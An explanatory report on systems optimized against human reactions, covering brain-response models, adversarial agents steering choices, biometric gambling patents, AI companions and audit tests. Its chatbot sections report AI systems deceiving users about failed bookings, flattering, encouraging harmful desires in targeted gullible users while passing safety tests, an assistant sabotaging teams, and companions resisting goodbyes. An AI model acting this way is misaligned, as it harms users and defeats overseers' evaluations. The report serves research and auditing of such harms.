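Sahu and Pandey tested this on 48 popular YouTube videos. YouTube shows which parts of a video viewers replay most, and the researchers compared this curve with the overall strength of the brain activity that TRIBE predicted for each second of the first minute:

$$e_t = \sqrt{\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V} P_{t,v}^2}$$

*P* is the predicted activity at point *v* and second *t*, and *V* is the number of points on the brain's surface. Because of the squares, a strong fall in activity counts as much as a strong rise. The researchers also removed broad trends over time from both curves, since people often replay openings regardless of what they contain.

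After this correction, the average correlation between predicted brain activity and replays was 0.058, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.15. The soundtrack's loudness did about as well, at 0.040. Separate measures for areas concerned with vision, hearing or value did no better. Sahu and Pandey also estimated how similarly different viewers' brains would respond, because an earlier study had linked similarity in measured brain activity to audience preferences, but this estimate did no better either.

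In a more elaborate analysis, the researchers trained a program to predict replays from the full pattern of predicted brain activity, but it learned the typical shape of a replay curve. Its predictions correlated 0.47 with replays of videos it had not seen, and so did a control that used only the average replay curve of the other videos. When the researchers removed the typical shape more thoroughly, the correlation fell to 0.14, and the predictions matched other videos as well as they matched the right one. A company that skipped this check could easily believe that it had a working brain-based predictor.

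The result rules out a correlation above about 0.14 but not one below about 0.1. All the videos were already popular, and more than a third were music. The test also covered only the surface of the brain, so it left out the nucleus accumbens, a deep structure associated with reward. Sahu and Pandey cite studies in which measured activity in this and related areas predicted which songs or crowdfunding projects would succeed. Those studies compared whole items, not moments within a video, but they suggest the test may have missed the most relevant part of the brain.

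### Why a higher score may have little effect

An optimizer that works on a response model can exploit the model's errors. Among ordinary sentences, the predictions of Tuckute and colleagues correlated 0.30 with the responses of new readers. If the relationship is linear, a sentence predicted to score 2 standard deviations above average should produce a response only 0.6 standard deviations above average, and a prediction of 4 should correspond to a response of 1.2. The gap between prediction and response therefore widens as the search becomes more extreme, because the model has overrated a growing share of the top-ranked sentences.

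The response model may also fail altogether on material unlike its training data. Tuckute and colleagues tried editing random sentences step by step to raise or lower the predicted response. The edited sentences often read like lists of words. Those meant to raise activity raised it by 57 per cent, but those meant to lower it failed to do so, most likely because the response model had not been trained on word lists. Antonello and colleagues also got weaker responses from text unlike ordinary stories. They traced most of their failures to the response models, and had more success with voxels where response models built on two different language models made similar predictions.

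These errors offer people some protection, but a team can remove much of it by testing the best candidates on volunteers and retraining the model on the results. A live loop avoids these errors because a person supplies every score. It can still exploit the sensor, as MindPilot may have done through eye movements.

The optimizer can also change brain responses without affecting behaviour. A garbled sentence strongly activates the language network but gives nobody a reason to keep reading. On slot machines, small wins and disguised losses produced similar brain responses, yet players switched games more often after the losses. The replay test also suggests that brain responses and behaviour can differ, but only indirectly, because Sahu and Pandey did not alter any videos. An optimizer could push predicted activity far beyond anything found in their 48 ordinary clips, and the test does not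 show how viewers would react.

### How far this is from provoking fear or craving

The human experiments with brain signals steered responses to flicker, pictures and language. They did not try to induce fear or craving, and a method that works for one kind of response may not work for another. Vision and language are easier targets because they depend closely on what is on the screen, while craving also depends on a person's history and current state. The same advertisement may affect a smoker who has just had a cigarette differently from one who has gone without all day, but TRIBE v2 receives only the advertisement as input.

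*Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* comes closest to targeting fear. The researchers modelled the responses of the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain involved in fear and other emotions. They then used an evolutionary search to generate images that would strongly activate those models. The search maximised the predicted response, so its scores alone cannot show that the images would frighten anyone. Even a confirmed rise in amygdala activity would not necessarily indicate fear, because the amygdala also responds to pleasant things.

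Researchers would have to show that optimised images disturb people more than ordinary frightening pictures do before concluding that tuning images to brain responses can provoke fear. They could test this with participants' reports and skin conductance, and repeat the viewings to see whether the effect wears off. By the same standard, they would need evidence of craving that shows people want something more strongly or seek it more after seeing the optimised material.

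However, the spider program raised people's skin conductance without a model of the brain, so difficulties with brain-based tuning offer little reassurance about systems rewarded on simpler signals.

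## Learning agents that steered people's choices and ratings

Key presses, purchases and ratings are easier to record than brain signals, so researchers have been able to test more directly whether an optimizer can find human weak points that nobody pointed out to it. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained programs to steer people in three simple computer tasks. Training on people directly would have taken too long, because people respond slowly and the programs needed a great many attempts. The researchers therefore worked in three stages:

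1. People did the task in its ordinary form, and a neural network learned to predict each person's next action from what that person had seen and done so far.
2. A second program, the adversary, learned by reinforcement learning to steer this imitation network, which no longer changed.
3. New volunteers did the task with the adversary in control.

The imitation network is like a response model, except that it predicts behaviour instead of a bodily reaction. Its training minimised

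$$L = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \log \pi^n_t(a^n_t)$$

where π is the probability that the network gave to the action *a* that person *n* actually took on trial *t*. An action to which the network gave a probability of 0.8 adds only 0.22 to the total, while one to which it gave 0.1 adds 2.3. According to the *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, the networks had only 10, 8 and 3 memory cells for the three tasks. Dezfouli and colleagues kept them small to limit bad predictions in situations that never arose in ordinary play, since an adversary would tend to create such situations.

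| Task | People imitated | New people tested | Limit on the adversary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | 484 | 157 | Exactly 25 rewards for each option | 70% of choices went to the target, against 50% for an even split |
| Inhibition | 770 | 139 | Fixed number of each signal | 11.7 errors, against 9.5 with signals in random order |
| Trust, aiming for the most money | 232 | 209 | Five possible repayments, ten rounds | Adversary earned more than with random or fair repayments |
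| Trust, aiming for equal shares | 232 | 155 | Same | Smaller gap in earnings than with random or selfish repayments |

The choice task comes from a contest to bias people's choices, which Dan and Loewenstein launched in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019). People chose between two squares 100 times and earned a cent for each smiley face. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would carry a reward, and it earned a point whenever the person picked the target square. Each square had to get 25 rewards, so the adversary couldn't reward only the target square.

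In simulations, the adversary learned to assign the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to choose it. It first rewarded the target several times in a row. Once the player had settled on the target, it assigned rewards to the other square, where they counted towards the 25 but went uncollected. It then rewarded the target only occasionally, saving the remaining rewards for when the player strayed from it. Some simulated players returned to the target after one unrewarded try at the other square. For them, the adversary assigned a reward to the other square just after they had left it.

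These tactics were specific to people. The researchers trained another adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each option's value. That adversary steered 73.4 per cent of Q-learning's choices to the target, but only 58.1 per cent of the choices made by the network that imitated people. An optimizer that learns from a poor model of people may therefore steer real people badly. Even the adversary trained for people was less successful with the volunteers (70 per cent) than with the network that imitated them (76.4 per cent).

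### The task closest to a reflex

In the inhibition task, people saw 350 shapes one after another. They had to press the space bar for one kind of shape, such as an orange circle, and do nothing for another, such as a blue triangle. About 315 shapes called for a press and 35 did not. According to *Conditional generative adversarial networks applied to EEG data*, when most signals call for a quick response, people tend to develop an automatic one that is particularly hard to hold back, so they can press wrongly even while trying not to.

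The adversary could only change the order of the shapes, and it earned reward when people pressed at the wrong time or failed to press at the right one. Unlike the adversary in the choice task, it received no information about the person, only the trial number and how many shapes of each kind it had already used. Errors still rose by 23 per cent.

In the ordinary version, people were more likely to press wrongly late in the task, and the adversary moved more of the "do nothing" shapes towards the end. It still spread some of them through the rest of the task, probably because people can stay alert for a short stretch if the rare shape keeps appearing. The planner in the invented game made a similar compromise when it spaced out its noises so that the reaction could recover. The adversary learned its schedule from data, and the schedule worked on new people.

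The effect was small in absolute terms, about two extra errors in 350 trials. The averages may understate it somewhat, because Dezfouli and colleagues excluded anyone who made 32 or more errors, including anyone the adversary had pushed over that limit. But the adversary's volunteers took part after the researchers had collected the imitation network's training data, so differences in recruitment could explain some of the extra errors. The researchers also did not compare the adversary with a simple rule, such as putting more of the rare shapes late, which might have done as well.

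People learned the key press within minutes and got about 97 per cent of the trials right even with the adversary in control, so it is not a startle reflex like the blink that a burst of noise produces without any practice. The result is better evidence about timing, because the adversary, which had no sensor, found moments when people in general were less able to control themselves. A company could therefore tune a game on recordings from volunteers and then sell it without a sensor.

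### Winning trust and using it

In the trust game, a person received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds, worth a cent each, and could invest any part of it. The researchers tripled the investment and gave it to the adversary, which returned none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of it. One adversary's reward in each round was the money it kept:

$$\text{reward} = 3 \times \text{investment} - \text{repayment}$$

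People invest more after a generous repayment, so this adversary repaid generously at first and then cut back sharply. It returned up to 75 per cent when someone invested very little in an early round, and nothing in the last round, when there were no more investments to encourage.

The other adversary was trained by the same method but with a different reward, which came only at the end and was lower the further apart the two players' total earnings were. It also repaid well early on. A person who invests fewer than 5 units finishes the round ahead whatever the adversary does, so it had to encourage larger investments before it could even out the earnings. Once someone invested 10 units, it returned about 30 per cent of the tripled sum, which left each side with about 20.

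### Whether the learning mattered

People can design equally effective steering by hand. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the winning entry in Dan and Loewenstein's contest, which tested all its algorithms on 3,521 people. The team suspected that people like regularity for its own sake. Their program rewarded choices of the target in a regular pattern with slowly lengthening gaps, and stopped the pattern if the person tried the other option. With the same 25 rewards to assign to each option, it got people to choose the target 69.8 per cent of the time, almost exactly the learned adversary's result in a separate experiment.

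People who followed the pattern earned less money, finding 24.6 rewards on average, compared with 28 for those who divided their choices fairly evenly. Like the learned adversary, the program hid most of the other option's rewards while people were committed to the target. The adversary learned this trick without a psychological theory, but there is no sign that it found a deeper weakness than the psychologists did.

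Learning did help in *Learning to Lie* (2025). An AI assistant worked normally with teams of people for 10 rounds, then tried to lower their scores over the next 15. For 13 teams it planned its attacks with a model learned from data, and for 12 with a model based on a psychological account of how people make such decisions. Scores fell below the level projected from the first 10 rounds in both groups, but the fall was statistically significant only with the learned model, which also did significantly more damage than the other. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues have since used small networks fitted to people's choices to detect steering.

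Dezfouli called the research theoretical but its implications "potentially quite staggering" in a news release from CSIRO (2021), the Australian science agency where he worked. The tasks are less alarming, because participants had no initial reason to care which of two squares they picked, and a cent gave them little reason to think hard about it. The researchers also set each adversary's goal, so it learned on its own only how to achieve it.

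### Chatbots trained to please simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to get good ratings from users. Their main experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model even then, and the results now matter mainly as a demonstration of what this kind of training can do. Other language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples. They trained the chatbot on these examples, then repeated the process with the new version.

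| Conversation | What pleased the simulated users | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful desire, such as drug use | To encourage it |
| Booking, with a tool that always failed | Not hearing about the failure | To claim success or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on trying something risky | The good time they had if they tried it | To leave out the dangers |
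| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The chatbot had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all these conversations. Random variation in its replies was enough for it to find the harmful ones within a few rounds. Their low starting probability gave little protection, although Shang and colleagues proved that a low starting probability can protect their simplified learner from learning a bad action.

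Because most people don't want a therapist to encourage their addiction, Williams and colleagues ran a further experiment in which only some users were susceptible. They described those users to the chatbot as gullible or overly dependent on it. Even when just 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful desires while giving everyone else proper advice. This earns the most reward because both groups give high ratings to the responses they receive.

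The chatbot learned to target gullible users without being told who they were. In one version, the only difference between the two groups was their favourite colour, and it learned to give the harmful replies to people who liked red. In another, the opening messages didn't distinguish the groups, so it had to tell them apart during the conversation. It gave harmful replies to 75 per cent of the gullible users and, by mistake, to 20 per cent of the others.

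Standard evaluations mostly failed to detect this. Training often left the chatbot's scores on public tests for toxicity and sycophancy unchanged. With 2 per cent of users susceptible, its scores did not differ from the original model's. The tests did not contain the personal details that set off the harmful replies. Reading real conversations would work better, but at that rate, someone who read 34 at random would have about an even chance of seeing no susceptible user.

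Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, and both could backfire. They first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training. Even when these made up three quarters of the data, they barely reduced the harmful replies in the therapy conversations, but they improved the chatbot's test scores, so it looked safer than it was. The researchers then used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking conversations the chatbot stopped claiming false successes and steered users away from booking instead, which is harder to notice. In the therapy conversations, it could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline examples that the filter let through.

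When the researchers let the chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, so that reasoning was not a dependable check either.

These experiments used only simulated users, which the researchers set up to reward bad behaviour. The results show what training can do if some users rate this way, but not how many real users do. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) partly addresses this by testing models on people in the United States, Britain and India, in conversations about public policy, finance and health. It separately measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether people change their beliefs or decisions. The distinction is useful because a chatbot can try to manipulate someone and fail, or change their mind by fair means.

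### Evidence from real users

Meta's experiment with "Love Reactions", in which a chatbot learned to say "bye" too often, involved real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* reports that only about one message in 1,000 gets such a reaction. Meta trained a model to predict the reactions and used its predictions as part of the chatbot's reward. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the most heavily trained chatbot received 28 per cent more reactions, or about 1.28 per 1,000 messages. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The same chatbot scored 16 per cent lower on helpfulness and asked about half as many follow-up questions.

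Needless goodbyes are far milder than encouraging theft or drug use. Meta also trained the chatbot on separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, which may have prevented worse behavior. But the team looked mainly at average scores and sample conversations, so it could have missed harm aimed at a small group.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harm of this kind in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They searched for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, replace the person's value judgments or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

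In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk received thumbs-up more often than the average conversation. A chatbot trained on these ratings would have some incentive to produce more such conversations. The data cannot show that any training had this effect, and people who rate conversations may not be typical users. Still, some users later regretted what they had approved of in the moment. They sent personal messages that Claude had written for them, then felt that the words were not their own.

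Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that current training on human feedback may reward models for manipulating users. In studies they cite, training a model on whether it had convinced people made it more persuasive. They also warn that training models to be truthful can instead reward subtler deception, as filtering did in the booking conversations. But they find little systematic evidence that manipulation by AI is widespread or especially effective outside the laboratory, where people hear competing views and have more to lose by being wrong. Companies have had trouble with feedback in practice. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because it flattered users too much.

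### What carries over to bodily signals

People can withhold a rating, unlike a startle, but this protects them only from tricks they notice. The simulated users who were told that their booking had succeeded were pleased because they did not know it had failed. A voluntary rating does not reveal this kind of deception, and a bodily signal probably would not either, since a person who believes a lie is likely to be as relaxed as one who has heard the truth.

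Ratings are much easier to learn from than involuntary reactions. A thumbs-up belongs to one particular reply and costs nothing to collect. Love Reactions are rare, but Meta had enough users to train its prediction model on 100,000 messages that got one and 900,000 that didn't. The analysis of the tutoring robot covered only 18 children. Skin conductance is also slower and harder to interpret. How quickly chatbots learned to exploit ratings is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a system with a sensor would learn.

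The method of Dezfouli and colleagues needs far less data. Recordings from 232 to 770 people were enough to train adversaries that worked on new people, and a games company could collect that many with cheap wristbands. But their adversaries chose among at most five actions at a time, and the imitation networks only had to predict key presses and investments, which a computer records without error. A model of sweating would have to predict a much noisier signal, in a game with many more possible events.

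A sensor might make targeting easier. The chatbot had to infer who was susceptible from descriptions and conversation, whereas a sensor would show directly which players react most strongly to a sudden noise. A game rewarded for arousal could then play sudden noises only to those players and give everyone else puzzles. None of these experiments tested targeting with a sensor, but a trial that reported only average enjoyment could easily miss it.

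## What patents, companies and regulators show about real products

Slot machine makers have patented designs that react to a player's pulse, pupils, facial expression and brain waves. A patent shows what a company wanted to protect, and often why. It doesn't show that anyone has built or sold the invention, and patent examiners generally don't test whether it works.

WMS Gaming obtained the patent *Wagering game machine with biofeedback-aware game presentation* in October 2012. *Biofeedback for a gaming device, such as an electronic gaming machine (EGM)* (2012), now owned by LNW Gaming, followed two weeks later. Sorey, Nelson and colleagues (2020) described a third machine, for the slot-machine maker IGT, in *Electronic gaming machines and related methods with player emotional state prediction*.

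| Patent | What the machine senses | What it changes | Stated aim | How it decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMS Gaming | Pulse, blood pressure, temperature, pupils, shifting in the seat | Pace, music, animation | To keep players interested and excited | Compares readings with the player's baseline |
| LNW Gaming | At least one bodily signal, plus the surroundings | The game or the surroundings | To maximise entertainment value | Links each reaction to an event in the game |
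| Sorey and colleagues | Unspecified biometric data | Some aspect of play | Unspecified | Predicts the emotion that an event will cause |

The WMS machine can store a player's baseline on a card or server and refine it on later visits. In the patent's example, a fishing game adds frogs, jumping fish and seagull noises when the readings suggest boredom, and cuts them back when the player is already excited. This keeps excitement within a range, as the driving game of Parnandi and colleagues did, so the design does not call for pushing a reaction as high as possible. The motive is still commercial, since the patent suggests that players in a better mood may play for longer.

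Some of the science in the WMS patent is poor. It describes pupils as widening when a person is happy and shrinking when the person is upset, but unpleasant things widen them too, so the machine could mistake anger for happiness. The patent also lists frequencies of sound, light and electromagnetic radiation that might improve a player's mood, including one of 1.05 cycles a second that supposedly helps hair grow and regain its colour.

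LNW Gaming's patent describes machines that adjust only to wins and losses as relying on "rather rough guesswork" about what players enjoy. If a player's pulse jumped as a bonus round began, the patented machine would link the two and could store that link under the player's identity. The granted patent claims a method for "influencing the emotional response" of a player, but that phrase was not in the same claim in the original application. According to the application, designers can also use the stored reactions in future games. A design team that did so would be an optimizer, and near-misses would probably stand out in its data, as they did in the Waterloo recordings.

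The IGT machine uses a response model to predict how the player will feel after an event such as a loss, so it can adjust the game without waiting for a slow bodily signal. It is unclear from the patent's abstract whether the model keeps learning once people are playing. An earlier version, which IGT patented in 2013, can estimate a player's emotions from events in the game, much as Valve's AI Director estimated arousal from injuries.

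### Triggers and rewards

In these patents, a bodily signal mainly serves as a trigger that determines when the machine acts, whereas a reward would determine which actions it learns to repeat. A machine that plays livelier music whenever someone looks bored will not switch to a sudden bang, even if that would work better, unless a designer adds the bang.

*Electronic gaming machine and method for detecting player emotion* (Ditton, 2019), an Incredible Technologies patent, describes a machine that infers emotion from the player's face, how hard they press the buttons and the time between games. If the player seems bored, the machine might turn up the music or brighten the screen. If the player seems frustrated, it might slow the music or mention the odds of eventually winning. Stored rules govern most of this, but in one version an AI system tries out responses to find "which ones increase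 play the most".

That version rewards the system for how much a person plays. The player's reactions bring no reward by themselves, as in Rosenberg's scenario of the sponsored couple praising their car. But the system could learn to provoke any reaction that led to another spin, and it would have no incentive to help a frustrated player stop.

Two of the patent's claims also cover changing a player's chance of winning in response to facial expression, timing or force. Ditton acknowledges that regulated jurisdictions generally prohibit changing the odds during play, and suggests using the feature where this is allowed. A learning system that controls the odds could do far more than one limited to lights and music, because it could discover which pattern of wins and losses keeps each player betting.

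Other companies have patented, or applied to patent, machines that use different sensors. *Gaming machine and method for evaluating player reactions* (Schwartz, 2022) describes an Aristocrat machine that reads the player's face through a camera. When the player's expression is not positive, the machine takes an action meant to make it positive. The patent's abstract does not describe any learning from these reactions, but smiles would become a reward if Aristocrat tried many such actions and kept those that most often produced a smile. *Gaming System And Method Employing Electroencephalograph Player Related Signals* (Froy, Idris and colleagues, 2020) pairs an IGT machine with an EEG device.

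In *Methods and apparatus for controlling casino game machines*, Keilwert (2018) used muscle sensors worn by the player and chose adjustments that would make the player more likely to keep playing. These sensors record voluntary movements, which a player who understood the system could withhold.

Idris, Tang and Russ (2021), in *Determining a player's emotional state using player gaze movement at gaming devices*, proposed tracking players' eyes to detect boredom or fatigue and then re-engaging their attention. The machine could also use the same camera to protect players, by blocking the bet button until they seem ready to use it or checking that they have read a message on the screen. The WMS patent likewise mentions stopping play for someone who is obviously drunk. Whether a tired player gets a livelier game or a suggestion to go home depends on what the owner wants.

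### Video games and the Apple headset

Video game companies have patented similar ideas. Patent Arcade's *U.S. Patent No. 7,698,238* summarises a system that a German subsidiary of Sony patented in 2010. The system measures heart rate, blood pressure or temperature, infers the user's emotional state and edits the content accordingly. Patent Arcade's *U.S. Pat. No. 12,005,351* reproduces a later patent in which a game changes according to the player's estimated arousal. The patent says people usually call such measurements "unconscious or involuntary", and part of their appeal is that players cannot easily fake them.

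In 2014, Stanford University announced a working prototype of a game controller that measures the player's physical reactions. Corey McCall, a doctoral student in Gregory Kovacs's laboratory, fitted an Xbox 360 controller with sensors for heart rate, blood flow and breathing, and used accelerometers to detect how hard the player was shaking it. McCall suggested that a game could add zombies when a player got bored, and become calmer or suggest a break when a child became too absorbed.

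A few games with bodily sensors went on sale, including *Tetris 64* and the horror game *Nevermind*. *Tetris 64*, for the Nintendo 64, read the player's heart rate through a sensor on the ear and changed speed in response. Both games ran closed loops in people's homes, but their designers wrote the rules, so neither could learn a new way to raise a player's pulse.

Sterling Crispin, a former neurotechnology researcher at Apple, described research there that involved deliberately strengthening an involuntary reaction. Crispin published the account on Twitter in June 2023, on the day Apple unveiled its Vision Pro headset. One result was predicting that a person was about to click on something. The pupil reacts before the click, partly because the person expects something to happen, so according to Crispin, software could monitor the eyes and redesign the interface in real time to "create more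 of this anticipatory pupil response". Other research involved flashing images or playing sounds in ways people might not notice, then measuring their reactions.

The immediate purpose seems to have been to work out what people intended to do, and a larger pupil response is easier to detect. But mental effort and threats also widen the pupil, so an interface rewarded for larger responses might score well by making its buttons confusing or their effects worrying. A simple check would be whether people still chose the right button as quickly after the redesign.

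Crispin gave no results for the redesign idea and wrote that much of the work was confidential, so the account doesn't show how far Apple tested it. Apple has not announced such a feature for the Vision Pro, and the company prevents apps from detecting where the wearer is looking before the wearer selects something.

### What online gambling companies disclose

Australia's communications regulator, ACMA, also oversees online gambling. Its *AI and interactive gambling* (2026) found that licensed betting companies use AI to set odds, personalise promotions, create content and detect harmful or fraudulent gambling. The betting company Tabcorp puts new offers in each customer's app every day, based on behaviour, interests and the time of year. Its rival Sportsbet uses software to select home page content and which odds to show, based on real-time data.

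These systems use behavioural data, and ACMA mentions biometrics only for checking identity. An executive at Bragg Gaming described its offers as reflecting "a nuanced understanding of player sentiment", but a company could infer sentiment without a sensor, for example from a run of losses followed by larger bets.

ACMA relied on public information available up to December 2025, and it warns that some companies are reluctant to disclose how they use AI. The fact that it doesn't mention bodily signals is therefore weak evidence that companies don't use them. ACMA also warns that some commentary on AI in gambling is speculative, so a lack of disclosure is no reason to assume that companies do use them. The economics are a better clue, because a betting app already records every bet, deposit and visit at almost no cost. A pulse reading would have to improve on those records enough to justify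 asking customers to wear a sensor.

Another limit of the review on the question of provocation is its focus on licensed betting on races and sports. Online slot machines, with their near-misses and disguised losses, are illegal in Australia, but Australians still spent an estimated 12.45 billion Australian dollars on online gambling in 2024, about 2.5 billion of it at online casinos. The companies whose games most resemble those in the slot-machine experiments may therefore be the least likely to explain their methods to a regulator.

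Companies also use behavioural data to find customers in trouble. Mindway AI, whose software Tabcorp uses, claims to detect at least 87 per cent of the cases that human experts would identify. That figure doesn't measure how many customers the software flags by mistake. A system that recognises someone chasing losses could suggest a break or send a well-timed betting offer. ACMA cautions that commercial uses of AI may put engagement and revenue ahead of reducing harm.

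### Advertising scores from predicted brain activity

Marketing tools built on TRIBE v2, Meta's model of the brain's response to video, can score a clip without a sensor, before anyone has watched it. An advertiser who re-edits the clip to raise the score, then scores it again, is optimizing the clip for the brain response the model predicts.

The makers of such tools benefit from claiming that a high score means a more effective advertisement, and their claims are not evidence that it does. Success stories from customers wouldn't prove it either, because an advertiser who buys a scoring tool may also spend more on the campaign. A fair test would show high-scoring and low-scoring versions of an advertisement to randomly chosen viewers and compare what they remember or buy.

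Suppose the scores of competing drafts correlated with their real effectiveness as weakly as TRIBE's predictions did with YouTube replays, at 0.058. The highest-scoring of ten drafts would on average score about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing it would improve effectiveness by only 1.54 × 0.058, or about 0.09 standard deviations. Tools this weak would have little effect on advertisers' results or on viewers. This could change if a company retrained the model on its own customers' reactions, because the reward would then be much closer to what the company wants.

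### Companions that don't want to say goodbye

AI companions, chatbots that act as friends or partners, influence users' emotions without measuring their bodies. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults. Thirteen also shared parts of their chats. The participants used services ranging from companion apps such as Replika to general chatbots such as ChatGPT.

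Many of the companions kept conversations going. One young man told his companion that he felt better, which could have ended the chat, but it asked him to describe the feeling. Another participant had decided to delete her companion after an exam, but its farewell made her "second-guess everything". A third woke each morning to her companion asking whether she really loved it, and it kept asking whatever she answered. She and others came to feel responsible for their companions' wellbeing.

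In the most extreme case, a woman tried to leave a possessive chatbot companion and it threatened to kill itself. This frightened her enough that she avoided such relationships afterwards. Another user had based the companion on a mentally ill character from a book, so the chatbot may have been playing its part as written. The threat is therefore poor evidence that training taught the chatbot to stop people from leaving.

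Chen and Hiniker coined the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for designs that exploit people's impulse to care for a relationship in ways that benefit the product and harm the user. They point out that companies profit when users invest in these relationships. But interviews and chat excerpts can't show whether a behaviour came from a reward for longer conversations, a company's instructions, a user's chosen character or the love stories in a model's training data. They also can't show how common the behaviour is, because the researchers recruited partly by contacting people who had posted about their relationships online.

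Meta's experiment with Love Reactions produced a chatbot that was too quick to say goodbye, which suggests that the choice of reward matters a great deal. Rewarding the number of messages would be more likely to favour the constant questions that the participants described. Companies could help settle this by publishing what they rewarded when training each version of a companion and how often that version tries to prolong a goodbye.

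Some participants valued the same traits that others disliked. One, who is autistic, felt understood by a companion that claimed to be autistic too, and thought the 40 dollars he paid was worthwhile for his mental health. Another enjoyed being told that she was right and her boyfriend was wrong. The problem is harder to judge when users enjoy the behaviour, as with Everitt and Hutter's imaginary drug, than when they don't want it. One woman told her companion that she disliked how it turned every topic to sex, and it kept doing so.

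### What OpenAI wrote about thumbs-up data

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a rare case of a company publicly linking a change in its training to unwanted behaviour in a product. OpenAI released the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. It explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

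The update combined several changes, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI had considered each change beneficial individually, but it came to believe that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user ratings can favour agreeable replies and had probably amplified the problem. This is OpenAI's own diagnosis, and it did not publish an experiment that removed only the ratings.

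OpenAI's tests before the release had looked good, and a measure of what users liked in the moment suggested that the small number who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers, who were asked to think about the model's behaviour, had reported that it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy among those it used to decide on releases, and it released the model because the other results were good.

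A thumbs-up is a voluntary act, so the chatbot wasn't exploiting a reflex. OpenAI collected the ratings and used them to train a new version, so the chatbot also wasn't learning during each conversation. But the update reached a very large number of people within days, which experiments with simulated users can't reproduce, and public complaints helped OpenAI notice the problem. A system trained on pupil size or pulse might prompt fewer complaints if its users didn't know what it was responding to.

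### No public case of live training on bodily signals

Hume AI, which makes software that responds to tone of voice, may have the closest thing to a product trained on people's expressive reactions. When it launched its Empathic Voice Interface in March 2024, the company said the system learns to produce vocal responses "optimized for user satisfaction". Maginative's *Hume AI Raises $50M Series B, Unveils Empathic Voice Interface* reported that the product was designed to improve itself by learning from users' reactions. A voice can tremble or brighten without the speaker intending it, so a system that learned this way would be rewarded partly on involuntary signals.

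Hume AI's *Emotional Intelligence Is a Training-Time Property, Not a Prompt* describes a different kind of reward, which comes from human raters who judge recorded speech, for example on whether a reply suited the moment and acknowledged what the user's voice conveyed. This is closer to considered judgment than to a live reaction. The company also wants to keep this reward separate from the one for completing a task, so that a model can't make up for ignoring the task by sounding warm, or complete the task by disregarding a customer's distress.

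Both descriptions could be accurate if Hume AI has used more than one kind of training. Neither is detailed enough to show whether a caller's sigh or laugh has ever changed how the software behaves towards the next caller. The company's marketing is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the software provokes these reactions.

No public evidence shows that any product has been trained live on its users' bodily signals, let alone that one has learned to provoke them. Finding such a case would take a description of the reward, a record of how the product's behaviour changed as the signals came in, and some evidence that users had the reaction without the benefit it was supposed to indicate. Companies rarely publish any of these. Most phone apps have probably never tried bodily signals, because clicks and ratings are so easy to collect. That reasoning is weaker for headsets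 such as the Vision Pro, which already track their wearers' eyes to work.

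## Detecting a system that provokes reactions

A sensor can give the same readings whether a system has learned to entertain people or to provoke them. An auditor therefore needs information that the reward leaves out, above all what people think of the experience later and how they would have reacted to a different version.

### Four tests

| Test | Data it needs | Sign of provocation |
|---|---|---|
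| Compare reactions with considered judgment over time | Readings and delayed ratings from the same people, starting before the training | Reactions grow while ratings stay flat or fall |
| Give an untrained version to randomly chosen users | A saved copy from before the training, and the same measurements for both groups | The trained version gets stronger reactions but no better ratings |
| Remove a suspected trigger | A timed log of events, and permission to alter the product | The score collapses, but ratings hold up or improve |
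| Look for users who get different treatment because they react more | A log of what the system showed each user, and a measure of each user's reactions beforehand | Strong reactors get more of the trigger and like the product less |

Ratings over time can mislead if unhappy users leave. Suppose half the players rate a game 8 out of 10 and half rate it 4, for an average of 6. If half of the unhappy players quit, the average among the rest rises to 6.7, though nobody likes the game any better. The auditor therefore also has to question people who have stopped playing.

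Random assignment controls for other things that change while a system trains, such as the season or the mix of players. Both versions should run until the novelty wears off. The trained version should also stop learning during the test, or it may find a new trigger as soon as the auditor removes the old one.

Replacing a trigger is usually better than deleting it, because a deleted sound leaves a gap that players may notice. Scarfe and colleagues, for example, replaced their slot machine's jingle with an unpleasant sound. To test timing, an auditor can play the same noises at random moments. If the score falls, the system had been timing the noises in a way that raised it.

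An auditor can test for targeting without live participants by feeding the system recordings from a strong reactor and a weak one, then comparing what it does next. In ordinary use, strong and weak reactors may also differ in age or skill, and this method removes those differences. But a recording can't react to what the system does, so the test is realistic only for the first few decisions.

### An audit with invented numbers

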